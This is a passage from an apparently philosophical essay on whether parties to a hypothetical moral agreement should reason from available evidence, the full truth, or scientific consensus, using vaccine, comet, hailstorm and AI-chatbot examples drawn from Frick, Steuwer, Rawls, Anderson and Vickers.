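Schroeder (2022), in *Rationality in Retrospect*, defends the importance of the facts in another way. Amy may take one of three envelopes. The first contains \$1,000. One of the other two contains \$1,500 and the other is empty, but she does not know which. Schroeder agrees that the rational choice is the first envelope and that the correct choice is the one with \$1,500. He thinks Amy should ask what is correct when she chooses and ask what was rational only in hindsight, though it is natural to think the reverse. One of his reasons is that people cannot always tell what information they have, so rationality is a less dependable guide than it seems.

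This is a fair warning to anyone who uses the evidence standard, since people can misjudge evidence as well as facts. But it does not help Amy pick an envelope. If she doesn't know which of the other two holds the money, each is worth \$750 to her on average. She knows that the first envelope is not the correct choice, but she should still take it if it contains \$1,000. If it contains only \$200, she should gamble on one of the others.

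### Advice for people who do not know

It seems the truth standard could avoid this problem by drawing on Railton's theory, in which an informed adviser considers what to want on behalf of his uninformed self. Perhaps the informed parties should say which rule they would want for people who lack their knowledge, rather than for themselves.

An adviser who knows that drug C is the cure will want Jill to give it, even though she doesn't know this and would be taking a reckless gamble. Reminding him that she is ignorant makes no difference, because he knows what each drug would do.

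The adviser's recommendation can change if he cannot tell Jill which drug is the cure. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) makes this point with the miners case. No well-meaning omniscient adviser would tell the rescuers to block a shaft, without saying which, if they would then block the wrong one. The paper replies to *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, which denies that the objective "ought" is an authoritative guide even for people who know what it requires. Suppose Jill's adviser can say only "give A" or "pick one of the others". If he foresees that she would pick the deadly drug, he will tell her to give A, so a fully informed adviser can recommend the safe drug. But if he foresees that she would pick the cure, he will tell her to pick. Two doctors with the same evidence might therefore get opposite advice because one of them would make a lucky guess.

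A rule should give the same instruction to everyone in the same position. So the adviser has to choose one instruction for all the situations that Jill, given what she knows, might be in. In some of these B is the cure, and in others it is C. He must decide how much weight to give each possibility. If he uses everything he knows, he puts all the weight on the actual situation and recommends C again. If he uses the credences that Jill's evidence supports, he recommends A, but then his extra knowledge doesn't affect his choice and he is applying the evidence standard. Likewise, parties who know that the chatbot has no feelings will recommend precautions only if they set that knowledge aside and assume a 20 percent chance that it has them.

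When there are many similar cases, the adviser could instead weight the possibilities by how often each one actually occurs. A hospital that treats thousands of patients might want a rule based on such frequencies. But a frequency can be unknown, like any other fact. In Burri's example, a country's dog walkers cause 365 serious accidents in 365 million hours of walking, so on a frequency view of probability the risk is one in a million per hour even if nobody ever collected the data. A dog owner couldn't use a rule based on a figure nobody has. And there is no useful frequency for whether one particular chatbot has feelings, because it doesn't belong to a group of cases that people have already counted.

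An informed adviser could still help by saying how bad each outcome would be. Someone who knew what the chatbot's suffering was like, if it suffered, might correct the 100 in the table. But people without this knowledge must rely on their evidence to estimate that number too.

### When to find out more first

The evidence standard might seem to reward ignorance. A company that never investigates whether its chatbot can suffer may never have evidence that requires expensive protection. Kiesewetter raises this problem for his own view. If what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she has, she could make her decision easier by destroying some of it.

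Kiesewetter's solution is that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have if, from now on, she looked for evidence as she ought to. Suppose her evidence tonight suggests searching the medical journals, and a search would reveal that C is the cure. Then she ought to give C tomorrow, and she cannot avoid this obligation by going to bed early. If she goes to bed anyway and wakes up with no time left to search, she should give A, but she has already failed to do something she ought to have done. He does not hold her responsible for everything she could have learned. If a former colleague discovered the cure a few days ago and Jill has no reason to suspect it, the discovery does not affect what she ought to do.

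The company's relevant evidence therefore includes what it would have found by investigating as it already should, given its present evidence. Kiesewetter's view also helps a defender of the evidence standard explain why doctors studied oxygen. They were finding out what they ought to do next, even if their earlier treatment was justified when they gave it.

How much investigation is worthwhile depends on whether the results could change the decision. In the invented chatbot example, cheap precautions have an expected loss of 10. If people could learn the truth before choosing, they would always choose a rule with a loss of 0, so perfect knowledge would be worth 10 to them at most. Now suppose that researchers have a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the chatbot has feelings. A negative result has a probability of 0.74 and would lower the credence that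 the chatbot has feelings from 0.2 to about 0.03. No protection would then be the best rule, with an expected loss of about 2.7. A positive result would raise the credence to about 0.69, and precautions would still be best. With the test, the expected loss is therefore

$$0.74 \times 2.7 + 0.26 \times 10 \approx 4.6,$$

so the test is worth paying for if it costs less than about 5.4. If the test was right only 60 percent of the time, precautions would remain the best rule after either result, and the test would be worthless for this decision.

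Gathering information before fixing a rule is better when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the study plus any harm from the delay. The rescuers cannot wait, because the water is rising. Jill probably can, since John's complaint is minor, unless it will get much worse in the meantime. People deciding about the chatbot can adopt the precautions temporarily and choose a permanent rule when a study's results arrive. But if nobody can devise a test much better than a coin toss, they will gain nothing by waiting and may as well make the precautions permanent.

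## What happens to agreements about risk when the parties know the outcome?

Contractualists consider each person's objection separately, so they cannot add up expected losses across people, as in the chatbot table. When a principle only exposes people to a risk, people may object either to the risk itself or to the harm they eventually suffer, and these objections can differ greatly in strength.

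The strength of an *ex ante complaint* depends on the prospects a principle gives a person before anyone knows the outcome. If she has a one in a thousand chance of some harm, her complaint is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against suffering it for certain. The strength of an *ex post complaint* depends on the outcome she ends up with, however unlikely it was. Parties who already know the outcome can make only ex post complaints, because for them every probability is 0 or 1. Correcting their beliefs to the truth rather than to the best available evidence therefore affects which principles they can reject.

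### Three vaccines

The best-known cases come from the philosopher Johann Frick. As Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, presents them, a virus will kill one million children unless they all receive one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, independently of the other children.
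- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name because of a peculiarity in their genes.

Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. For Ann, one of the children, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth $0.999 \times 10 = 9.99$. Someone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. Frick argues that the same holds for every other child, so Vaccine 2 is justifiable to all of them. He rejects Vaccine 3, because doctors could not tell the 1,000 named children that it was ever in their interest.

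Now suppose the parties know which children Vaccine 2 will fail to protect, and Ann is one of them. Her complaint about dying rises from $0.001 \times 8 = 0.008$ to 8. (She loses 8 points rather than 10 because her alternative is life with a paralyzed leg, which Rüger thinks Frick overlooked.) The strongest complaint against Vaccine 1 is only 2, from children who would have stayed healthy with Vaccine 2. Ann can therefore reject Vaccine 2, and a million children will walk on crutches, although each of them had good reason to prefer Vaccine 2 before the outcome was known.

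Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that we ordinarily think it acceptable to immunize children against serious but nonfatal diseases even if the immunization will kill a few of them. Most people find it hard to accept that ex post complaints, which are made knowing the outcome, could rule this out. If such complaints could block immunization, they could also block aviation and bridge building. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's argument.

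Ex ante complaints also have awkward results. Suikkanen retells a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred laborers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. The only person who can operate the mine detector will catch pneumonia if she goes out. Hitting the mine would be ten times as bad as catching pneumonia, but each laborer has only a 1 percent chance of hitting it, so his ex ante complaint is a tenth as strong as hers. She may therefore stay in bed, which seems wrong when everyone knows that someone will be maimed.

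Rüger makes a similar objection using a vaccine that will fail for the 1,000 children who have a certain gene. Doctors have tested everyone, but their computer broke down before they could match the results to names. On the available evidence, each child has the same prospects as under Vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit this vaccine. If a technician restored the database, the vaccine would become impermissible, although neither the vaccine nor any child's genes had changed.

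In *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, Ossenkopp argues that ex ante contractualism fails to address some conflicts of interest. If a vaccine kills everyone with a certain gene, people with the gene and people without it have conflicting interests, even if nobody knows who has it. Vaccine 2 creates no such conflict, because one child's survival does not depend on another's death. Ossenkopp would keep ex ante complaints but adjust them for connections between people's outcomes.

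The broken database example supports correcting beliefs to the truth, at least about facts that already exist. Vaccine 2 is different if nothing about the children yet determines which of them will die.

### A comet over California

Michael Otsuka devised a series of cases that helps to separate these two kinds of ignorance. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes a comet that carries a deadly pathogen toward the United States. The government can contain it in a way that costs Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, one of his legs. Or it can protect Bob by putting the forty million people of California at risk. What happens in California depends on the case:

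- In *Dust*, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- In *Wheel*, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will spin indeterministically and drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian.
- In *Guns*, each Californian has a gun pointed at him or her, and each gun has an independent chance of one in forty million of firing.

In all three cases, someone who knows only the present evidence gives each named Californian a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. People run similar risks when they cross the road, so Bob's complaint looks stronger than anyone else's. Yet Otsuka thinks the government should sacrifice Bob's leg in Dust and Wheel, because one person will certainly die otherwise.

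Steuwer agrees about Dust but not about Wheel. He thinks the strength of a complaint depends on chance, not credence. In Dust, one Californian already has the predisposition, so that person's chance of death is 1, and the one-in-forty-million figure only reflects everyone's ignorance. In Wheel, nobody, including the person who eventually dies, has a chance of death greater than one in forty million when the government decides. Steuwer therefore allows the government to protect Bob in Wheel and Guns.

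Steuwer's parties in effect know every present fact but not the future, so they fall between the evidence standard and the fullest version of the truth standard. The table shows what the government should do if the parties compare only the strongest individual complaints.

| Case | Parties know today's evidence | Parties also know every present fact | Parties also know the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
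| Dust | Protect Bob | Sacrifice Bob's leg | Sacrifice Bob's leg |
| Wheel | Protect Bob | Protect Bob | Sacrifice Bob's leg |
| Guns | Protect Bob | Protect Bob | Sacrifice his leg only if someone would die |

Frick would accept the first column as long as identifying the Californian in Dust is impossible or too costly. He thinks it matters whether we can identify the person we owe a justification to. Steuwer replies that contractualists ask whether an action is *justifiable* to each person, not whether anyone has actually justified it to her. They already include complaints nobody raises, so it would be odd to weaken a complaint because nobody knows the victim's name. A president who said "I am sorry" to the Californian with the predisposition would be addressing one particular person, but if she apologized to "whoever is going to die" before the spin in Wheel, she would not yet be addressing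 anyone in particular.

Thinking of people by name can even hide a conflict between them. Steuwer imagines a doctor who must give two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, the same treatment. One has disease *x* and the other *y*, but she doesn't know who has which. If she thinks of them by name, their prospects are identical and they seem to want the same thing. But if she thinks of them as the patient with *x* and the patient with *y*, she sees that helping one means harming the other.

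This is also a problem for the *ex ante Pareto principle*, on which Frick relies. It requires choosing whatever option gives every person the best prospects. But Deborah's prospects under a treatment may differ from those of the patient with *x*, even if they are the same woman. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined and examines two ways to complete it.

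Steuwer's other main argument is that dooming someone is worse than exposing her to bad luck. He cites a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived his missions. The base could have raised the survival rate to one half by loading half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and sparing the other pilots, but it rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been no better if the pilots had boarded without knowing whose planes carried the extra bombs. Each pilot would have had a better chance of surviving, given his evidence, but half of them would already have been doomed.

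Defenders of the ex post view can reply that the victim in Wheel will die, just as the victim in Dust will. Everyone knows this in advance, and the fact that a wheel selects her seems a poor reason to ignore her complaint. Steuwer answers that she would not have been permitted to save herself from so small a risk if Bob would lose his leg as a result. If she could not favor herself that far, she cannot complain that the government, which had no reason to favor her, did not do so either.

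Guns is harder for the ex post view because nobody can be sure there will be a victim. The probability that at least one Californian dies is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{40{,}000{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63,$$

and there is a 26 percent chance of at least two deaths. Steuwer suggests that an ex post contractualist should consider the complaint of "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, and discount it for the 37 percent chance that nobody dies. A 63 percent chance of death still seems worse than losing a leg.

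But this makes a person's complaint depend on how many other people share her risk. Suppose polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical can prevent this but gives each person an independent one in forty million chance of dying. If the state government decides, whoever turns out worst off again has a 63 percent chance of death, so using the chemical may be impermissible. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, that chance is only about 1 percent, and the county may go ahead. Every other county of that size may do the same, although together they impose the same risks on the same people.

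Steuwer's own view depends on when the chances are measured. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, makes this point with a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet. Before someone spins the cylinder, the bullet has a one in six chance of ending up in the firing chamber. Afterward it is either there or not, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing which. Similarly, if the wheel over California has stopped but nobody has looked at it, Wheel has become a version of Dust. Anyone who corrects the parties' beliefs to match present facts must therefore specify a time, as the evidence standard already does.

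Zameska imagines having to either pull the trigger once with the revolver pointed at a person or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Zameska would destroy the box, although the probability of killing someone is the same. If you pull the trigger to spare the box and the box turns out to be empty, you have put the person at risk for nobody's sake. The chatbot is like the box, since there may be nobody there to complain. This reasoning would favor the users over the chatbot if both stood to lose equally. But Zameska admits that it also seems to favor destroying a box that might contain a hundred people, which many would take as a reason to reject the reasoning. Fully informed parties would not face this problem, because they would know whether the box was empty.

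### Deciding as if everyone knew

A person can sometimes work out what she would choose with full information without having it. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) describe two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both considerably impaired, at a level of 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. A second medicine would leave one child with full sight and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected level of 0.825. A guardian who cared only about Adam, and knew no more than Teresa does, would choose it for him, and Bill's guardian would do the same.

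If the guardians knew the outcome, the loser's guardian would object. Teresa would agree with the objection, because she thinks helping the worse-off child matters more than the small gain in the total. She doesn't know whether Adam or Bill would lose, but either way she would choose the medicine that gives both children 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it before she knows the outcome. Their *principle of full information* requires that if someone knows she would rightly rank two options the same way in every state of the world with a positive probability, she should rank them that way already.

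Dust meets this condition. There are forty million possible states, one for each Californian who might have the predisposition, and in every one somebody dies if the government protects Bob. If a death is always worse than the loss of a leg, the government should sacrifice the leg. Wheel also meets the condition if each place the ball could land counts as a state. For the principle to apply, the government needs to know only that the ball would kill someone wherever it landed.

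Steuwer can accept the principle and still resist this conclusion about Wheel. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that having had a fair chance may be part of the outcome, so dying after a good chance of survival may be less unfair than dying with no chance. They add that Teresa may need to know whether the chances are objective or merely reflect ignorance. If a real chance of survival weakens the victim's complaint enough, the government should protect Bob wherever the ball lands. The dispute is then about how much a chance is worth to someone who loses, which knowing the outcome does not settle.

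The principle does not apply to Guns because neither option is better in every state. If nobody would die, the government should protect Bob, and if somebody would die, it should sacrifice his leg. The principle does not apply to Jill and her three drugs for the same reason. It does not strictly rule out Vaccine 2 either, because there is a positive probability, smaller than one in $10^{434}$, that Vaccine 2 would save all one million children and so be better than Vaccine 1.

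So the principle covers fewer cases than its title suggests. If the wheel had a tiny chance of dropping its ball into the sea, the principle would not cover Wheel either. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do extend it to some ties, saying that Teresa should choose an option that is sometimes better than the other and never worse. But most real risks resemble Guns, because they might do no harm.

### When the loser is already known

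Knowing the outcome can also prevent people from sharing a risk. Suppose two farmers each own crops worth 200, and a hailstorm will destroy half the crops on exactly one of the farms. Each farm is equally likely to be hit. If the farmers agree to share the loss, each will end up with 150; otherwise, one will have 200 and the other 100.

The average is 150 either way, but a cautious farmer prefers the certain amount. For example, if she values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain

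$$\sqrt{200 \times 100} \approx 141.$$

Sharing is therefore worth about 9 to each farmer, and both will agree to it. Now suppose they learn from a perfect forecast which farm the storm will hit. The farmer whose farm will be spared would have to give up 50 and get nothing in return. If he is purely self-interested, he will refuse, and no agreement is possible.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. Although the forecast is true and free, both farmers would have paid beforehand to stop its publication. The forecast would have done no harm if they had already signed a contract. Perfect information can hurt people who need to make a deal with each other, though it can only help Jill, who is deciding alone.

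The effect matters for simulated agreements that use bargaining, such as Levine and colleagues' version, which multiplies everyone's gains together. Both farmers gain from sharing if they don't know where the storm will strike, but if they do know, the lucky farmer would lose by sharing and has no reason to agree to it. Fully informed parties may therefore settle on a less generous rule than parties who don't know the outcome.

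John Rawls avoided this by giving the parties in his theory only some of the facts. They choose principles for a society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their own talents, wealth, social position and values. They still know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work, so they can predict what a principle would do, such as whether farmers who share losses will stop protecting their crops. But a party who knew that her own farm was safe could favor principles that suited her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each party must care about everyone because she could turn out to be anyone.

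Rawls's parties can thus meet the truth standard for general facts while remaining ignorant of particular ones. In the vaccine case, they could know that a certain gene makes a vaccine useless without knowing whether they have the gene. Harsanyi handled this ignorance by supposing that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone, which leads her to favor the highest total well-being. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that this treats a conflict between Adam and Bill as if it were a gamble within one person's life.

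Scanlon's parties have no veil, and each knows her own circumstances. They are less exposed to the Hirshleifer effect because they want to justify themselves to each other rather than simply get the best deal. The lucky farmer would rather keep his 50, but the other farmer would then have only 100, and an extra 50 matters more to her than to someone with 200. Her complaint against his refusing to share is therefore stronger than his against sharing, and he can see this even after the forecast.

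Scanlon's parties still face a problem related to the one among bargainers, where someone who knows he will be lucky can refuse to share a loss. A party who knows she will be unlucky can reject a risk that was worth taking for everyone, as Ann did with Vaccine 2. A veil of ignorance would solve this problem too, but only by hiding the fact that the truth standard was supposed to supply.

### Facts that do not exist yet

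So far, the discussion has assumed that there is already an outcome for the fully informed parties to know. That makes sense for a gene or a bullet in a chamber, but it is less clear for a roulette wheel that nobody has spun. Some philosophers hold that a statement about an undetermined future event is not yet true or false. On that view, the parties cannot know where the ball will land, because there is no fact about it yet. Others think that such statements are already true or false, even if nothing in the present determines which.

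Steuwer points out that the second view would not help much. Even if there is already a truth about where the ball will land, that holds only if the government actually spins the wheel. If it sacrifices Bob's leg instead, the question is where the ball *would* have landed, which has no answer on most standard theories. Parties to a hypothetical agreement constantly face this problem. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon's original method was to imagine worlds that are identical except for the moral principles people adopt. At most one of those worlds is actual, so most of the outcomes the parties compare will never happen.

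There may also be no unconditional prediction that would come true once the parties acted on it. Imagine that they are deciding whether to let hospitals use AI to read every X-ray or to require radiologists to keep reading some themselves. Suppose radiologists will lose the skill to catch the AI's mistakes within twenty years if they stop practicing, but not otherwise. If someone tells the parties that radiologists will lose the skill, they will require practice, and the prediction will be false. If someone tells them that radiologists will keep the skill, they will see no need to require practice, and that prediction will be false too.

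The obvious remedy, telling the parties what would happen under each rule, is difficult because the rules leave many details open. For example, "if hospitals may use AI for every scan, radiologists will lose the skill" doesn't specify which hospitals will buy which systems, how medical schools will respond, or how good the systems will become. Steuwer discusses the same problem with a coin. It may be true that the coin would land heads if someone flipped it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force were very slightly greater. But nobody can choose a force that precisely. People can only choose to flip the coin, and if they did, there would be a chance of heads but no fact that it would land heads.

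Steuwer uses this example to argue that there can be chances even if the laws of physics determine everything. The motions of all the particles might determine who wins the next presidential election, he argues, even though the complete history of people and ordinary objects does not. People choose between actions at the level of people and ordinary objects, so the chances at that level are the ones that matter morally. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them. Anyone who agrees with him has to say what the parties should believe about an event that nothing at the human level has yet determined, and the natural answer is a credence based on the evidence.

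Either way, the truth standard in its fullest form requires too much for the long-run effects of AI systems. An existing model either does or does not misread scans of patients with an unusual anatomy. The parties can be right or wrong about this, and if the model does misread the scans, those patients are in the position of the Californian in Dust. But how radiologists will work in fifty years is partly undetermined and depends on rules that people have yet to choose. The most anyone could tell the parties is how likely each result would be under each rule. This brings the truth standard closer to the evidence standard, but the two still differ because nobody knows the real chances of most long-run effects, and people can be badly wrong about them.

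The difference also affects which AI errors people can object to. Steuwer thinks a vaccine whose rare fatal reactions come from random mutations is easier to justify than one whose reactions come from a genetic predisposition, even if both kill one person in a million. Suppose one AI system misses a tumor in one patient in a million because of random scanner noise, and another misses it in every patient with a certain rare anatomy. On Steuwer's view, the patients with the rare anatomy have a much stronger complaint, even before anyone knows who they are. The parties therefore need to know whether errors are random or concentrated in one group, which a developer's average error rate doesn't show.

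*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. The example of the two farmers shows how self-interested parties could still agree to pay it. While nobody knows who will lose from a new technology, everyone has a reason to insure against losing. The winners no longer have that reason once they know the outcome, so it is better to make the agreement before then.

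## Does scientific consensus settle what the parties must believe?

Farmers who want to insure each other against hail before a storm have to agree on roughly how likely hail is. Suppose one of them farms on a hill and is certain that hail never falls on hilltops. He will refuse to join, even though he doesn't know where the storm will hit. Someone has to correct his belief before the farmers can all agree, and meteorologists are the obvious people to ask.

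The consensus standard makes this a general rule. A person can apply it without knowing the truth or weighing all the evidence herself. But experts can agree and be wrong, and the farmer may not see why he should listen to them.

### Controversial among whom?

John Rawls gave the best-known version of this idea in his theory of *public reason*. He held that people who decide the most important political questions should give reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies could all accept. They also need facts to work out which laws the principles of justice support. For these facts, they may appeal to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (Rawls, quoted in Tyndal).

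Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016), in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, complained that Rawls never explained when science is non-controversial or why citizens should have to keep controversial beliefs and methods out of political argument. They looked for a justification within his theory and concluded that none was available to him.

The missing definition affects which objections the parties can raise. Suppose they are considering a rule that AI tutors must teach evolution as established, and a creationist objects that the tutors would be teaching children something false. Biologists do not dispute evolution, but many citizens do. If agreement among scientists is enough, evolution is a *fixed fact*, meaning that until new evidence reopens the question, no party may reject it when objecting to a principle. The creationist would then lose his objection, though he would keep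 it if the public also had to agree.

Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, holds that a factual claim that matters to policy belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, sets out the reasoning. When people have to rely on what others tell them, they should rely on the most reliable sources available, and on many questions those are scientific institutions. Kappel concedes that some rational and well-informed people will not accept his view, but he maintains it because he thinks it is well motivated, a position he calls dogmatism.

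Kappel's view may make a contractualist uncomfortable, because it offers the creationist a justification that everyone knows he rejects. But Scanlon also ruled out objections that rest on reasonable mistakes. The alternative, requiring everyone to accept a policy's factual basis on their own terms, is also drastic. Reid describes an argument about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, that depends on mathematical models very few people understand. If that were required, this fairly mainstream law and a great many others could not be justified.

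Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, offers the creationist and the farmer a friendlier argument. He borrows from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine the idea that scientific reasoning is an upgraded form of everyday reasoning rather than a different kind. A farmer who asks his neighbors whether it hailed on the hill last year is already doing a little meteorology, so he should be able to see the value of a hundred years of hail records. The idea is less helpful with computer models. In an example that Reid takes from another philosopher, a state defends a law by saying that computer models show it will improve environmental health, a claim few people can check.

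People may still be owed some justification for the facts behind a rule. Two neighbors with the same values might disagree about banning a pesticide only because one of them thinks it causes cancer. The rule depends on that factual question, so whoever loses the argument has as good a claim to an explanation as she would in a dispute about values, although she is not entitled to a rule that fits her belief. It is not obvious what the explanation should contain if she can't follow the toxicology.

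### Reasons to trust the experts

Reid argued in an earlier article (2019), to which Tyndal replied, that expert consensus is necessary but not sufficient for a fact to be fixed. If the public disagrees with the experts, the claim is fixed only when all reasonable citizens would agree that there is reason to defer to the experts. Citizens decide this by examining the experts' credentials and how the consensus formed, not the evidence itself. Reid thought it would be wrong to exclude people from public deliberation for denying facts that nobody could reasonably expect them to accept.

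As Tyndal presents the view, scientists who have agreed among themselves still have to listen to questions and objections from outside the field. If they cannot or will not answer, people have a reason to reject their claims.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, had already worked out how someone with a high school education and an internet connection could judge scientists. Such a person can ask four things:

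- Do they have the expertise? Anderson ranks people from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field. The weight of their testimony rises steeply once they are actively publishing research in it.
- Are they honest? Conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents all count against them.
- Do they answer criticism? A scientist who avoids peer review, or who repeats a claim after others have refuted it, is not a responsible source.
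- Do the trustworthy experts agree? Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by scientific academies can show this.

Her example for the third question is a man who says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he hasn't answered the paleontologist.

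Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using only results near the top of a simple web search. She soon found a survey showing that 75 percent of published papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans still rejected it. Anderson blamed irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient to their values. She thought these people could judge whom to trust but were not disposed to do so.

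Idealization seems to suit this situation, since a party who used the abilities that Anderson describes would defer to climate scientists even if the actual person does not. Tyndal accepts this, but he points to a harder case, in which the scientists have patiently answered every question and the idealized citizen still lacks sufficient reason to believe them. He shares Gaus's worry that idealizing the citizen further, until he agrees, would no longer justify anything to the real person. Tyndal does not say exactly how much idealization would stop people from ignoring experts they ought to trust without taking away their right to make up their own minds.

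Tyndal adds that this problem may affect Rawls less than other philosophers. Rawls applied public reason to constitutional essentials and basic justice, which are abstract enough to depend on few scientific findings. A rule about what an AI system may say about a drug interaction depends directly on such findings.

By 2024 Reid was less hopeful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed severe restrictions based on incomplete and quickly changing knowledge, and experts disagreed about much of it. Anderson's questions are fairly easy to answer about climate science, where the consensus is stable and has long been examined, but they were much harder to answer about lockdowns. Reid also doubts that anyone could draw a sharp line between experts and laypeople on such a question, since many people knew something relevant and nobody knew everything.

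One remedy is to expect more from laypeople, such as looking for gaps in their own knowledge or questioning experts directly. Reid thinks some demands of this kind are fair. For example, someone who wants the government to buy a drug because of a hoax article could have spent ten minutes checking it. But if the demands are high enough to deal with a pandemic, very few people will meet them, and ordinary, careful citizens will count as unreasonable under the theory.

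This disadvantage is smaller when a hypothetical agreement corrects people's beliefs than when a theory excludes the people themselves. A party who wrongly believes that a vaccine causes autism loses one objection when the procedure removes the belief. She can still object to an AI system that lectures her or passes her questions on to her doctor, and her objection counts as much as anyone else's. Reid's condition is still useful when a developer has to defend the rule to the actual woman, because the developer needs to be able to tell her why she should trust the people who contradict her.

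### Agreement without evidence, and evidence without agreement

In the oxygen case, the study provided strong evidence against the agreed treatment as soon as it appeared, but doctors who had not read it kept giving the treatment. For a while, the consensus standard and the evidence standard would have given the parties opposite beliefs about the treatment.

*Measuring social consensus* (2024) treats the weight of the evidence for a theory and the extent of scientific agreement about it as two separate measurements. Hardly anyone measures the agreement properly. In practice, a committee agrees on a statement or gatekeepers assert that a consensus exists, and nobody measures opinion across the whole scientific population. The gatekeepers can also use the existing consensus to judge whether new evidence is plausible. If they reject findings for contradicting it, the consensus will last whether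 or not it is true.

Agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the people who agree would have noticed a mistake. Suppose ten laboratories each run a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. A single positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If all ten tests are independent and positive, they multiply the odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million. But if nine of the laboratories just copied the first one's answer, the odds rise only by a factor of 4, even though the same number of laboratories agree.

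This is why Anderson wants the experts to be diverse as well as numerous. Experts with different methods, evidence and habits of thought are more likely to catch each other's errors, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

The philosopher Peter Vickers has turned this thought into a test. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that a scientific claim is safe from future reversal when two conditions hold:

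1. The relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse.
2. At least 95 percent of that community would describe the claim as a "scientific fact".

Vickers advises people applying the test not to analyze the scientific evidence themselves. According to *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science*, he reasons that the evidence for a major claim is so vast, and takes so many specialties to assess, that no individual scientist could master it. Even a scientist who spent years trying would see it from a single and perhaps biased perspective.

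Examples of scientific facts in the short essay *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press) include continental drift, the existence of dinosaurs many millions of years ago, and the sun being a star. The essay says that nobody in the history of science has overturned a claim that met its test for a scientific fact. It argues against a long tradition that includes Karl Popper, who thought that later evidence could refute even the most solid scientific claim, and Thomas Kuhn, who thought that facts belong to a scientific framework and can disappear with it in a revolution.

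The historical record is less conclusive than it sounds. Nobody polled the world's physicists in 1850, so someone has to judge in retrospect whether 95 percent of a field would have called a claim a fact. If a claim that seemed to meet the test turned out to be false, a defender of the test could say that the scientific community had not been diverse enough. A long record without failures would make a high failure rate very unlikely, but it could not show that the rate is zero. If 1 percent of claims that met the test were false, and all the false ones had since come to light, historians who checked 300 independent claims would still have a 5 percent chance of finding no failures, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

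Polling scientists today is also difficult. Coda Story reports that Vickers wants to set up an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus, and that he tested the idea by asking scientists a question about the color of grass. Some answered that color is an objective property of grass. Others said that only light exists physically, and that green is what people perceive when molecules reflect certain wavelengths. The answers were nearly worthless as data, though the high response rate encouraged him.

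### Why single findings fail so often

A simple calculation shows that Vickers's claim can be true even though many published findings do not hold up and doctors have had to abandon treatments they once used every day.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each study detects a true effect 80 percent of the time and wrongly reports a nonexistent one 5 percent of the time. The scientists will get 80 correct positive results and $0.05 \times 900 = 45$ false ones, so 36 percent of their positive findings are wrong. If they repeat each of those 125 studies independently, they will confirm about 64 of the true findings and 2 of the false ones, and the share of errors will fall to about 3 percent. A third round will reduce it to about 0.2 percent.

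| Independent positive studies | True findings left | False findings left | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2 | 64 | 2.25 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.11 | 0.2% |

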